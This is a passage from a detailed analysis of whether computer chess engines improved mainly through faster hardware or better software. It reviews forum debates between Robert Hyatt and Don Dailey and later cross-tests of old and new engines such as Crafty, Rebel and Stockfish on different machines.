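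Grace then tried to divide the 120 points among the hardware changes. Two doublings in the number of cores should have been worth 60 to 120 points, and the 64-bit system about 30. She concluded that this left 0 to 30 points for doubling the processor speed, but the subtraction actually gives a range of −30 to 30. Forum folklore puts the gain from doubling the speed at 60. Although the date and the change of machine were known, the estimate is unreliable because it subtracts one rough figure from another.

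Chessqueen, posting on the forum TalkChess, concludes that changes in hardware distort the SSDF's year-by-year figures too much for them to measure progress in programs. Only two of the SSDF's machines, the Pentium 90 and the Athlon 1200, are suitable for such a comparison.

### Newer estimates

Tom Adamczewski's 2022 estimate for computer chess falls between the earlier ones. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, he kept clock speed fixed and found that hardware had been roughly twice as important as software, which gives software about a third of the improvement. However, a comparison that adjusts only for clock speed counts the gains from extra cores and longer machine words as software gains.

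*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a study of how research effort turns into progress, converts Stockfish's rating gains into savings in computing at about 99 Elo points per doubling. It finds that the engine's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, equivalent to about 63 Elo points a year. This is a rate of software progress, not a share, but it depends on the same uncertain conversion between Elo and computing. The 99-point figure agrees with Stockfish's gain from a 1 percent speedup in one-minute games, but the gain from eight times the thinking time is only 73 points per doubling. At 73 points, the same rating gain would mean that efficiency grew by 82 percent a year.

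If computing power had doubled every two years over the same period, software would account for 56 percent of the combined gain at 99 points per doubling and 63 percent at 73 points. Both figures are well above the 12 percent from Thompson and colleagues. They also cover a much shorter period, which includes the large jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted NNUE.

### Why dates do not separate the causes

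Machines and programs improved together, so an engine's date is a good guide to both. In the data from Thompson and colleagues, the year alone accounts for 88 percent of the variation in engine speed. Because of this overlap, adding the year to the regression as a stand-in for software would roughly triple the standard error of the estimated value of computing power, from 16 points per tenfold increase to about 46. The resulting 95 percent range would span about 55 points per doubling, which is wider than the gap between 50 and 100 points per doubling.

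*Estimating Idea Production* encountered a severe case of the same problem in data on American productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The two series had a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating two of the model's parameters.

More historical data would not separate hardware gains from software gains, because programmers write for the machines they have. A search method that helps only at high speed tends to appear once fast machines are available. Software can also affect hardware, since a team with a promising program may find it easier to obtain a fast machine. According to mclane in *The future of computer chess*, Martin Bryant, who wrote the engine Colossus Chess, also believes that hardware and software progress are connected.

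In the worked example with branching factors of 3 and 2, the old program gains 2.1 plies from each tenfold increase in speed, and the new program gains 3.3. A historical record would contain only the old program at 100,000 nodes and the new one at 100 million, a gain of 16.1 plies for a thousandfold increase. A regression on speed alone would attribute the whole gain, including the interaction between hardware and software, to speed. Its estimate would be 5.4 plies per tenfold increase, more than either program actually gains. A regression on the date of the program would attribute all 16.1 plies to software.

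Gundlach and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a function of time, but much of the apparent progress may depend on the larger amounts of computing used at later dates.

The historical record is much better evidence of how strength and computing power rose together than of how much hardware contributed by itself. Engines gained roughly 240 Elo points for each tenfold increase in positions searched per second, over a range of some eight orders of magnitude. This trend is useful for forecasting as long as programmers keep improving their programs and adapting them to new machines at about the same pace relative to hardware. It doesn't reliably predict what would happen if machines stopped getting faster but programmers kept improving their programs, or how strong a 1980s program would be on a modern computer.

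## The 2010 tests with Crafty and Rebel, and the dispute over what counts as hardware

Running an old engine on a modern computer tests a combination that the historical record lacks. Robert Hyatt did this in September 2010 with his own engine, Crafty, and concluded that faster hardware had added about twice as much to its strength as better software had. Don Dailey, who wrote the engine Komodo, accepted Hyatt's measurements but thought Hyatt had measured the wrong thing, and concluded from the same games that software had contributed more.

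### Hyatt's test of Crafty

Hyatt still had the source code of Crafty 10.18, which he treated as a 1995 program, although he released it only after it had played in a 1996 championship. He compared it with version 23.4, his strongest in 2010. In the TalkChess forum thread *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, posting as bob, he said he ran both versions against the same opponents on one core of a 2006 Intel processor. The old version needed changes to communicate with the software that ran the games, but he left its chess-playing code alone. In another thread, *harware vs software advances*, he said his first runs gave each side 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move.

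Each version played two runs of 30,000 games. The old one scored 22 percent and the new one 66 percent, a difference of about 360 Elo points. Dailey used an earlier figure of 377, calculated when the old version had played only 1,327 games.

Both versions searched about 4 million nodes per second on a test position, so the new version's lead did not come from speed. The new version reached depth 19 after 38.5 million nodes, while the old one reached depth 12 after 25.8 million. The formula relating nodes to depth gives average branching factors of about 2.5 for the new version and 4.1 for the old. Hyatt warned that the plies of the two versions were "nowhere near equivalent".

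He then estimated what faster hardware was worth. In *Final results*, he put the old version's speed at 20,000 nodes per second on a 90 MHz Pentium, a typical PC processor of 1995, and 30 million on a six-core Intel i7. That is a ratio of 1,500, but six cores searching together waste some of their effort. Hyatt's rule of thumb for Crafty was

speedup = 1 + 0.7 × (number of cores − 1)

Six cores therefore give an effective speedup of 4.5 times over one core, which brings the total effective speedup to about 1,125 times. Hyatt rounded this to 1,024, or ten doublings.

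To find the value of a doubling, he ran the old version with half its normal thinking time and then a quarter, while its opponents kept all of theirs. It lost 76 points the first time and another 88 the second. At roughly 80 points per doubling, ten doublings come to 800 points. Software's 360 points are then 31 percent of a total gain of 1,160.

Hyatt did not particularly trust either the 360 or the 800, but he was fairly confident about the ratio between them. The 800 is less reliable because he had tested the old version at speeds equivalent to about 4, 2 and 1 million nodes per second, and the Pentium was fifty times slower than the slowest of these. He expected the loss from each halving to grow at lower speeds, which would increase hardware's share. He had planned to slow the program all the way to its 1995 speed, but his usual opponents were too strong, and it was already scoring only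 10 percent against them at quarter speed.

The calculation also puts the hardware change before the software change. The new machine adds 800 points to the old program, and the new program then adds 360 on the new machine. Hyatt did not run the new program at the old machine's speed, although he suspected that its lead over the old program would be smaller there. If that lead were 250 points, for example, software would account for 22 percent of the same total when counted first.

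One core of Hyatt's test computer was about 200 times as fast as the 1995 Pentium, so in a 10-second game it searched about as many nodes per move as the Pentium would in a game of 33 minutes per side with 20 extra seconds per move. His 360 points may therefore be weaker evidence of software's value in slow games on modern hardware than the label "new machine" suggests.

The one-third figure later reached readers outside the forum. VandeWettering (2014) had expected software to matter more, but in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* accepted Hyatt's result as evidence that this was wrong "at least for Crafty". The qualification is important because Hyatt insisted, in the thread *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, that every program has its own split between hardware and software gains, since some use new hardware better than others.

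### Dailey's reckoning

Dailey wanted to know how much chess programming in general had improved. He posted as Don in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, where he added 300 points to Crafty's gain of 377 because Rybka 4, the best engine of 2010, was more than 300 points ahead of Crafty on the rating lists. That made 677 points of software progress in 15 years. At 60 points per doubling of speed, hardware would have needed 11.3 doublings, or a speedup of 2,521 times, to contribute as much. Hyatt's highest estimate of the hardware speedup was 1,500 times, so Dailey concluded that software had contributed more.

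On these figures, software's lead is narrow. A speedup of 1,500 times is 10.6 doublings, or 633 points, which leaves software with 52 percent of the total.

If the question is about the best available engines, adding Rybka's lead makes sense only if Crafty was level with the best engine in 1995. Hyatt thought Crafty was competitive with anything at the time, and two versions of it finished third and fourth in the 1996 championship. But later in the *harware vs software advances* thread, Uri Blass argued that an engine called Genius had been stronger on a single processor. If Genius was 100 points ahead of Crafty, only 200 of Rybka's 300 points count as progress by the best engines.

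Hyatt himself had at first planned to add 200 to 300 points for Rybka. During the argument he became reluctant, saying that Crafty might have a serious flaw, and later that another program might gain more from modern processors. There is a little evidence against the second explanation. In an earlier thread, *Hardware vs Software*, Blass had cited tests in which Rybka 3 ran on a single 1.2 GHz processor against two strong engines running on four 2.4 GHz cores. Rybka won one match 20–19 and drew the other 20–20. The matches were short, but they suggest that Rybka's advantage did not depend on the newest hardware.

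The two men also disagreed about the value of a doubling, which Dailey put at 60 points and Hyatt at 80. Dailey noted that Crafty gained about 100 points from running on four cores instead of one. By Hyatt's rule, four cores are worth 3.1 times one core, or 1.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 61 points. This is compatible with Hyatt's 80, because his evidence came from a 1995 version playing very fast games, where extra time usually helps more, while Dailey's came from rating lists.

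### A hundred times faster or a thousand

Dailey's own test used Rebel, Ed Schröder's engine from the 1990s. It ran 55 times faster on a modern notebook than on a 90 MHz Pentium. The fastest i7 was almost twice as fast as the notebook, so Dailey put the total speedup at about 100 times on one core. He also found a report that calculating a million digits of pi took 32 minutes on a Pentium 90 notebook and 12 seconds on a modern one, a ratio of 160.

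The table shows software's share of the total gain for each combination of the main choices. It uses Crafty's final gain of 360 points instead of the early figure of 377, and treats a factor of 1,024 as ten doublings and a factor of 100 as 6.6.

| Hardware speedup and value of a doubling | Crafty alone (360 points) | With Rybka's lead (660 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 times, 80 points | 31% | 45% |
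| 1,024 times, 60 points | 38% | 52% |
| 100 times, 80 points | 40% | 55% |
| 100 times, 60 points | 47% | 62% |

Hyatt's assumptions are at the top left, and the ones most favourable to Dailey are at the bottom right. Adding Rybka makes the largest difference. Software passes 50 percent only when Rybka's lead is counted and either the speedup or the value of a doubling is also lower. Hyatt was right on his own figures when he replied that hardware would keep its edge even with another 200 or 300 points for Rybka, and Dailey was equally right on his.

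Most of the tenfold gap between the two speedups comes from which hardware improvements each one includes. Hyatt put Crafty's gain on a single processor at 250 times, and the rest came from using six cores. Rebel could use only one core. As a 32-bit program, it also could not benefit from 64-bit arithmetic or the eight additional registers (the processor's fastest storage) available in 64-bit mode. Another participant in the *harware* thread took an early estimate of 80 times for Rebel and multiplied it by 6 for the cores and 2 for 64-bit operation. The result was 960, close to Hyatt's overall figure for Crafty.

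Dailey also objected to the Pentium as a starting point. A comparison of hardware has to hold something constant, such as price or size, and he thought Hyatt had arbitrarily chosen the manufacturer. Faster workstations were available in 1995, including some with DEC's 64-bit Alpha processor, which Dailey had used. Hyatt answered that nearly everyone in computer chess had used Intel PCs then and still did. If rare machines counted, he could start from a Cray supercomputer, on which his previous engine, Cray Blitz, had searched 7 million nodes per second in 1994. The six-core PC's 30 million nodes per second is only about four times as fast, although the two engines' nodes may not be comparable.

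Both positions are reasonable, because the right baseline depends on whose gains are being measured. The Pentium is a good baseline for what an ordinary owner gained, and the Cray for what the best-equipped team gained. The PC's far lower price is also hardware progress, but nodes per second do not measure it.

### What counts as hardware

Some improvements need both a new machine and a program that can exploit it. Elsewhere in the same thread, Hyatt and Dailey argued over several of them.

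The first was 64-bit code. Crafty had used 64-bit bitboards from the start, so on the 32-bit Pentium it needed two instructions where a 64-bit processor needed one. Dailey argued that this handicapped Crafty in 1995 and exaggerated the later gain from hardware. He proposed a correction of 3 to 2, and was willing to allow 2 to 1. Hyatt replied that Crafty had been as fast as any engine on 32-bit machines, and that he saw no basis for Dailey's figure. The correction they argued over at length hardly affects the result. At 80 points per doubling, a correction of 3 to 2 removes 47 points from hardware's total and raises software's share from 31 to 32 percent, while 2 to 1 raises it to 33 percent. Timings of 64-bit and 32-bit versions of the same engine are better evidence of the size of this effect.

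Multi-core search matters more. Hyatt credited the whole gain from extra cores to hardware because parallel search was not a new idea. He had first run a parallel search in 1978, won the world championship with two processors in 1983, and by 1989 had a better design than the one Crafty used in 2010. Dailey objected that writing a good parallel search was hard work that made some engines better than others. He added that if parallel programs existed in 1995, so did parallel computers, and the comparison should start with a parallel computer.

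Dailey's second point is strong, because Hyatt dated the idea to before 1995 but counted the machines only from after it. Hyatt also acknowledged that no chess engine for PCs had a parallel search until Crafty, and that he first released a version with one in early 1997. For PC owners, both the software and the affordable machines arrived during the period under study. The 4.5-fold speedup from six cores is worth about 174 points, at 80 points per doubling of speed. If all of those points were credited to software, its share would rise from 31 to 46 percent.

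Compilers, which translate source code into a processor's instructions, are also hard to classify. Dailey asked whether a better compiler was a hardware or a software advance. A participant in the earlier *Hardware vs Software* thread cited Proebsting's law, a half-serious rule that better compilers double computing power every 18 years. Over 15 years, that would make programs about 1.8 times as fast. Hyatt's hardware figure includes any such gain, because he compared the old version's speed in 1995 with its speed after he recompiled it on a modern machine.

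The last example is the hash table. The newer processors fetched memory in 64-byte blocks, known as cache lines. Crafty 23.4 kept its hash entries in groups of four to suit these blocks, so a single fetch could bring in a whole group. Hyatt regarded this as adapting the program to new hardware and thought it misleading to call it a software improvement.

He proposed counting chess-related ideas that are essentially independent of the machine as software progress, and changes made only to run faster on new hardware as hardware progress. His own test did not follow this rule, because it credited software with whatever had changed in Crafty's source code and hardware with everything else. Version 23.4 contained the new hash arrangement and 10.18 did not, so any benefit from it became part of the 360 points for software. The benefit of better compilers went to hardware, although compilers are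 programs.

Dailey suggested asking whether a change could reasonably have been made on the old hardware. This test works well for some changes, such as bitboards, which programmers had used on older computers. But an idea can run on an old machine and still be worth much less there. Hyatt conceded a similar problem with his own rule, noting that an aggressive form of null-move pruning would have been risky in the 5-ply searches of 1990.

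The hash table as a whole raises the same question. In the earlier *Hardware vs Software* thread, Dailey had argued nearly the opposite, that hardware had caused by far the most gain. He counted the hash table as a major advance that had to wait for enough memory, and asked whether it was hardware or software. michiguel answered that it was neither, because the gain came from the two together.

### Dividing the credit two to one

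Partly to show how messy the question was, Hyatt suggested splitting the credit for these joint gains. If programmers adapted a program to new hardware, the hardware would get two thirds of the credit and the programmers one third. If they added something that had been impractical on older hardware, the shares would be reversed.

By his own figures, software's share could be anywhere from 21 to 43 percent, depending on how the gains that needed both hardware and software are divided. Hyatt estimated that higher clock speeds accounted for a factor of 30 at most, or about five of the ten doublings. If the other five, worth about 400 points, all required programmers to adapt their programs, a third of those points would go to software, raising its share to 43 percent. If all 360 points of software progress depended on faster machines, a third of them would go to hardware, and software's share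 would fall to 21 percent. If both were true, the transfers would nearly cancel, leaving software with 32 percent.

The rule's result also depends on whether the machine or the idea came first, as with any division based on history. Suppose a new processor and a new way of storing the board together add 60 points, but neither adds any alone. The rule credits software with 20 points if the programmer wrote the code in response to the processor, but 40 if the programmer had the idea years earlier and was waiting for a machine that could run it.

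A fixed ratio could still be a useful accounting convention, like the Shapley value, but applying it requires the same cross-run tests to measure each joint gain.

### Testing in the other direction

About a year later, Hyatt and Dailey partly agreed. Dailey called the question basically unresolvable, because running a new program on old hardware gives a different answer from running an old program on new hardware, and people can choose whichever supports their case. Hyatt agreed that a proper test would have to do both, and he did not expect the two results to be close. He explained that programmers in the 1990s left out evaluation ideas that were too slow for their machines, while modern programs include these ideas, which would slow them down on an old machine.

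Kai Laskos approximated old hardware by giving both programs very little time. He played 3,200 games between Houdini 1.5, a leading engine of the time, and Shredder 9, and reported the results in *harware vs software advances*, the thread where Hull questioned his method. Each engine had a twentieth of a second per move and a 1-megabyte hash table, which Laskos considered roughly equivalent to normal games on a computer from 12 to 14 years earlier. Houdini scored 95.9 percent, a lead of 546 rating points. Shredder 9 was about 20 points stronger than the best engine of 2002, so Laskos put the software gain over nine years at 566 points, against 300 to 350 for hardware.

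Matthew Hull objected that Shredder had not been written or compiled for modern processors, which made the old program look weaker than it should. Others pointed to better compilers, 64-bit operation and the instruction for counting bits. Laskos eventually conceded that such changes might have made Shredder 80 percent faster, which he valued at about 70 points. He lowered his estimate for software from 60 points a year to 55 and left hardware at 35, which gives software 61 percent of the combined yearly gain.

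This is good evidence that new programs did not need a lot of computing to beat old ones. The exact margin is less certain. When discussing how to run such tests, Hyatt had warned that Elo is unreliable for direct matches between engines hundreds of points apart, and recommended a chain of opponents of intermediate strength. Laskos's hardware figure was also an estimate, not a result from the same games. Shortening the thinking time also does not fully recreate an old computer, because a fast modern processor still has its large caches and modern instructions.

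### Must software progress fit an old machine?

In October 2025, mclane revived the argument in a stricter form. If chess algorithms had really improved, he proposed, a modern engine should be able to beat Schröder's Mephisto Nigel Short, a 1993 chess computer, on the same hardware. That machine had a 5 MHz 6502, a processor type used in 1980s home computers, with 64 kilobytes of permanent memory for the program and 8 kilobytes of working memory. He argued that progress that did not fit within those limits might be hardware progress.

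The proposal is partly sensible because, as mclane had earlier pointed out, larger memories made hash tables possible and gave programmers room for more elaborate evaluation functions. An engine that fits the old machine and beats the old program would show a software gain that needs no better hardware. But if the engine failed to do so, that would not show that the remaining progress came from hardware, since the larger memory would have done little for chess without programs to use it.

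A participant called syzygy mocked the choice of machine. By the same reasoning, he said, there had been no software progress since 1948, because programmers in the 1980s had far better hardware than Alan Turing had then. He also cited a match in which a 2020 version of Stockfish, which did not yet use NNUE, decisively beat the 2005 engine Fruit 2.1, although Fruit had a thousand times as much thinking time. He said that this Stockfish would have run well on a 2005 computer and that 512 megabytes of memory would have been more than enough. If so, the match is strong evidence of software progress on 2005 hardware, but it does not show how much of that progress would remain with only 8 kilobytes of memory.

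Christopher Whittington, another chess programmer, agreed that a 6502 was a poor test, since its limited instructions would force programmers to rewrite everything. He proposed restricting Stockfish without NNUE to 64 kilobytes of memory for its tables and playing it against an engine from before 2005. He expected Stockfish to win, but still thought hardware had made most of the progress possible. His example was an endgame table, which stores perfect results for positions with few pieces. He asked whether it is hardware or software progress when more memory allows someone to build a table for 11 pieces instead of 10. The method may be unchanged, but someone still has to compute the larger table, and a player without enough memory cannot use it.

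No one in these exchanges reported building a modern engine for the 6502, and Blass pointed out that hardly anyone has a reason to. Michael Chaly, who follows Stockfish's development closely, noted that engines small enough to fit in 4 kilobytes had reached ratings of about 3000, but they ran on modern computers.

Blass also suggested a way to improve Schröder's old engines without making them larger. Someone could emulate them on a modern computer, perhaps a thousand times faster than the original, and use test games to find better weights for the evaluation function. He guessed that this might add 100 points. The improved engine would still fit in the old machine and would count as pure software progress under mclane's test, even though finding the new weights required a modern computer.

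## Running old and new engines at each other's speeds, 2014 to 2021

In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) set out to refute a claim he had overheard from two strong players, one a grandmaster, that all of chess engines' progress over the previous ten years came from faster computers. He ran an old engine on a fast computer and a new engine on a phone. In 2020 and 2021, hippke, who had proposed filling in all four cells of the two-by-two table, published longer tests that covered more years of progress.

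### A phone against a desktop

Komodo 8, then at the top of the rating lists, ran on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop PC with a four-core Intel i7. Silver owned Shredder 8, the best engine of ten years earlier, but chose the later, stronger version because Shredder 8 could use only one core. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, and the engines played each of three opening positions twice, with colours reversed. Komodo won four games and drew two, a 5–1 score that the rating formula converts into a 280-point lead.

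Silver timed how long Komodo took to search 20 plies from the starting position on the phone and on the i7 desktop, and reported that the phone was about 50 times slower. In *Komodo Android Experiment*, he gave the times as 580 seconds on the phone and "14 seconds or 7" on the i7, a ratio of 41 or 83. One reader of the article objected that phones were only 8 to 10 times slower than an i7 on ordinary benchmarks. For this match, the ratio from Komodo's search times is the right one, because it measures how much computing Komodo lost by running on the phone instead of the desktop.

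Six games are too few to measure the lead precisely, since a true lead of either 100 or 500 points could produce a score of 5–1. Silver stopped at six because the phone version was only an analysis tool and he had to enter every move by hand. Still, if programs had not improved at all, Komodo should have lost nearly every game with a fiftyfold handicap. Some readers pointed out that a 2006 program could not use the newer instructions of a 2014 processor, and one wanted a rematch on a 600 MHz Pentium III. That is a fair objection to the margin, but missing instructions are unlikely to have cancelled a factor of 50.

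The match set the new program on the slow machine against the old program on the fast one, which are the two mixed corners of the table. If the new program wins, software's averaged (Shapley) share is more than half, whatever the values in the other two corners. The fast machine's fiftyfold speed advantage is also probably far more than desktop PCs gained in the eight years between the two engines.

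### Stockfish 8 on a 1994 processor

*Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) estimates that an ordinary PC could have matched Garry Kasparov in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him, if it had run Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. hippke limited the number of nodes Stockfish could search and had it play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older engines. He converted the node limits into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a general measure of processor speed, and then into the years when computers reached those speeds. Stockfish fell below 2850, roughly Kasparov's rating, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994 runs at 70 MIPS.

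MIPS predicts chess speed poorly. Stockfish 9 searches about 47 nodes per million instructions on an AMD Ryzen 1800, but only about 20 on a 150 MHz Pentium. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke therefore used reported speeds for Stockfish on actual PCs, and moved the date to 1997.

He also published the ratings behind the estimate. He started from Stockfish 8's rating of 3302 on the CCRL, an independent rating list based on games between many engines. In those games, the engine averaged 22.5 seconds per move on a 2.4 GHz Athlon, or 17.5 million nodes per move. He then halved the nodes repeatedly, played each version against the next slower one, and added up the rating losses. The table shows every second step.

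| Nodes per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 4.4 million | 3268 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 273,000 | 3030 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first halving led to a loss of 14 points and the last to a loss of 335. The losses clearly grew overall, but the individual steps are noisy. The faster versions played about 100 games per match, which leaves a margin of error of about 40 to 70 points either way, and even with 1,000 games the losses did not grow steadily.

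The date depends on thinking time as much as on the processor. Interpolating in the table gives about 83,000 nodes per move for a rating of 2850. That is 3,700 nodes per second at 22.5 seconds per move, but only 460 at three minutes. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, hammerklavier ran Stockfish 6 on real machines of the period. It searched 500 to 1,000 nodes per second on a 33 MHz 486, 1,400 to 2,000 on a 133 MHz AMD chip of the same family, and 6,200 to 7,400 on a 75 MHz Pentium. Even the slowest of these was fast enough at three minutes per move, so the original date of 1994 looks like a cautious estimate.

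The rating itself is less certain. Kasparov earned his rating against people, while Stockfish's comes from games against other engines, so 2850 may not mean the same strength in both groups. In another thread, *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, hammerklavier reported running Stockfish 7 at about 180,000 nodes per move. It won every game against a phone version of the engine Genius, and he estimated its strength at 2500 or 2600. The table would put Stockfish 8 at about 3000 at that node count. His figure was an informal guess and perhaps meant as a minimum, but a gap of 400 points is a reason not to rely on the exact year.

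### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

The second half of Christiano's proposed experiment required running an old engine on modern hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) began by comparing two good desktop processors, one from 2013 and one from 2021, each costing under $1,000. Stockfish searched about 10 million nodes per second on the older processor and 78 million on the newer one, about eight times as many.

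Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to match it. With eight times the computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points. The CCRL rating list put Stockfish 13 ahead by 379 points, while the Stockfish project's own tests, in which new versions play old ones, put it ahead by 631. Dividing 189 by each figure gives an estimate that computation explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress, and algorithms 50 to 70 percent.

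This division is flawed because both rating gaps are between the two versions on equal hardware and therefore include only software gains. The total gain from Stockfish 3 on the 2013 processor to Stockfish 13 on the 2021 one also includes the hardware gain. Adding the hardware gain to the smaller gap gives a total of about 189 + 379 = 568 points, and adding it to the larger gap gives about 820. Hardware's share is then 33 or 23 percent, assuming the gap between the versions is about the same at both speeds.

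One can check this without a rating list. The new processor supplied a factor of 8, or three doublings, and the new program was equivalent to a factor of 32, or five doublings, so the processor's share was three out of eight, or 38 percent. The same figures cast doubt on the 631 points. If three doublings were worth 189 points to Stockfish 3, five should be worth about 315, or less if returns diminish.

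The games behind the estimate lasted 30 seconds or less. Christiano asked how much less computation Stockfish 13 needed to match Stockfish 3. In a ten-game test, hippke found the two level when Stockfish 13 searched 375,000 nodes per move and Stockfish 3 searched 10 million, a factor of 27.

### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

To cover a gap of 25 years, hippke needed a 1990s engine that could play automated games. His and Christiano's first choice was Fritz, but it had supported the standard interface only since 2001. He used Rebel 6 instead because Ed Schröder had converted that old engine of his to the interface.

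In a first overnight run Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows a large gap but doesn't measure its size. He then rented a server and ran 18 sets of games at once. Each engine had one processor core, 128 megabytes of memory, and a minute for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move. In 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18, all with White, and lost the rest. He calculated a difference of 941 points, with a margin of error of 63. The true margin is probably wider, because the engines played without opening books and many of the games may have followed similar lines.

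To turn this into hardware and software shares, he used a CCRL rating of 3630 for Stockfish 13, which put Rebel on the server at 2689. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in a 1996 SSDF list. These ratings filled three of the table's four corners.

| | Pentium 90 | Modern server |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 13 | not measured (estimate: 3200) | 3630 |

The new machine closed 274 points of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel and Stockfish, so hardware accounts for 23 percent of the gap and software for 77 percent. Before running the test, the tester had predicted 30 and 70 percent, give or take 10 percentage points, in the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

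The estimate in the fourth corner, which is not his, assumes that Stockfish 13 would lose as many points on a slow machine as Stockfish 8 did. Stockfish 8 lost about 430 points when it went from 17.5 million nodes per move to 90,000, the number he equated with a Pentium 90. Hardware's share would then be 35 percent if the machine changed last, against 23 percent if it changed first.

The figure of 90,000 nodes is hard to reconcile with his other data. He gives Stockfish's speed on a 75 MHz Pentium as 6,200 nodes per second. A 90 MHz Pentium should search about 7,400 per second, and would reach 90,000 in 12 seconds. But *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* gives the time control as 40 moves in two hours, or three minutes per move. In that time, the Pentium would search about 1.3 million nodes, 15 times as many as he assumed.

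| Assumed nodes per move on the Pentium 90 | Estimate for Stockfish 13 there | Hardware's share if the machine changes last | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 3200 | 35% | about +160 points |
| 1.3 million | 3540 | 7% | about −190 points |

So whether the new program gains more or less from the new machine than the old program does depends on one uncertain input. Even the higher estimate is too favorable to Stockfish 13 in one respect, because its neural network would run slowly on a processor without vector instructions.

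The correction also affects the 274 points. If Rebel already had the equivalent of 1.3 million nodes per move on the Pentium, then 17.5 million is 13 times as much computing, not 200 times, and each doubling was worth 74 points instead of 36. At that rate, a machine 200 times as fast with the same thinking time would add about 560 points, or 46 percent of the 1,215. This is an upper estimate because returns diminish. He had asked whether 274 points were too little for 200 times the computing, and answered that returns diminish. It seems more important that Rebel did not get 200 times the computing, though diminishing returns also contribute.

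The increase in nodes per move may have been much less than 13 times. A core of the server ran Stockfish at 1.5 million nodes per second, about 200 times the speed of the Pentium. But the time control allowed only 2.1 seconds per move, so the engines had the equivalent of about 3.2 million nodes, not 17.5 million. That is 2.4 times what the Pentium searched in three minutes.

Moving from a Pentium 90 to a Pentium 200 MMX gave a similar speedup on real hardware. On the benchmark page of Rebel's website, the 200 MMX solved the test positions 2.4 to 3 times as fast. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) shows that Rebel 8 gained 72 points from the change of processor and Rebel 9 gained 82. If Rebel 6 gained about as much from the speedup in the server match, roughly 200 of the 274 points came from something else.

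The most likely source is the use of one rating from the SSDF list and another from the CCRL list. SSDF has since lowered its whole scale. SSDF (1995) rated Rebel 6 at 2321 on a 486, and the 2020 list rates it at 2199. On the Pentium 90, its rating fell from 2415 to 2308. Using the later figure and changing nothing else raises hardware's share from 23 to 29 percent.

Another of his results does not depend on ratings. Rebel 6 at the equivalent of 16 million nodes per move was about level with Stockfish 13 at 20,000, so the software gain was equivalent to having about 800 times as much compute. That is 9.6 doublings, compared with 7.6 for a machine 200 times as fast. At this target strength, hardware accounts for 44 percent of the combined doublings. The figure is approximate, and he did not report how many games it was based on, but it avoids both the mismatched lists and the difficulty of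 measuring an engine that loses almost every game.

He attributed the difference between his results for Stockfish 3 and Rebel to the length of time covered. Hardware's share was about 50 percent over 10 years and 22 percent over 25, because each doubling of computing adds less than the last. The explanation is sensible, but the two percentages are not comparable, because the first is the hardware gain divided by a software gain and the second is the hardware gain divided by the total. Dividing both by the total gives 33 and 23 percent, and the 23 percent is probably too low.

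### The 1995 champion and the double logarithm

Christiano later summarised graphs that hippke had made for Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion. He compared it with Stockfish 8 because that version has no neural network, which keeps computing spent on development out of the comparison. A team with Stockfish 8 could have won in 1995 with about 2 percent of the winner's computing; he had imagined it might need 1 percent. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's computing by a factor of far more than 1,000.

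Measured in doublings, the software gain is 5.6 and the hardware gain is at least 10, so hardware accounts for at least 64 percent of the total at 1995 playing strength. Christiano thought software contributed more at 2015 strength, because nobody could in practice scale the old program up that far. The right comparison depends on the purpose. He wanted to know how much an unexpected lead in software would be worth, and his answer was the factor of 50. By that estimate, a project arriving in 1995 with twenty years of extra chess programming could have spent one-fiftieth as much on computing as the leader. He expected a much larger factor against Deep Blue, which used far more computing than Fritz.

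A reply to Christiano put the reversal into a formula. Leaving out all constants, suppose that

Elo = log(log(computing)) + *t*

where *t* is time and the last term stands for steady software progress. Suppose also that computing grows exponentially, so that log(computing) = *t*. Then Elo = log(*t*) + *t*, and the rate of progress is

dElo/d*t* = 1/*t* + 1

The first term comes from computing and the second from software. Computing contributes more until *t* = 1, and software contributes more after that. At *t* = 9, computing accounts for a tenth of current progress. Because the formula has no constants, *t* = 1 does not correspond to any particular year.

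The formula is closely related to the earlier worked example, whose interaction disappeared on a logarithmic scale of depth. In that example, depth was proportional to ln(nodes), so if strength follows the logarithm of depth, the result is the same double logarithm as in the formula. The new program then keeps the same rating lead on every machine, but the old program has to raise its node count to a fixed power to catch up, so the computing it needs grows enormously at high strengths. Christiano's reversal could therefore happen even if programmers had never adapted their programs to bigger computers.

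In tests of Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3, the value of extra computing fell much faster than a simple double logarithm predicts. Under that formula, the value of a doubling is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the computing. That logarithm doubles between 4,300 and 17.5 million nodes per move, so the value of a doubling should halve. For Stockfish 8, it fell from between 200 and 335 points to between 14 and 28. For Houdini 3, it fell from 303 points at 2,000 nodes to 79 at 2 million. A curve that hippke fitted had extra constants for each engine, so it could bend more sharply. If extra computing loses its value this quickly, software overtakes hardware sooner than the formula suggests, but the direction of the change is the same.

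### Simulated and real old machines

Except for Silver's phone, these tests used fast computers and simulated slower ones by limiting the engine's time or nodes. As in Laskos's test, the processor kept its large caches and newer instructions, but here the engine also kept its memory.

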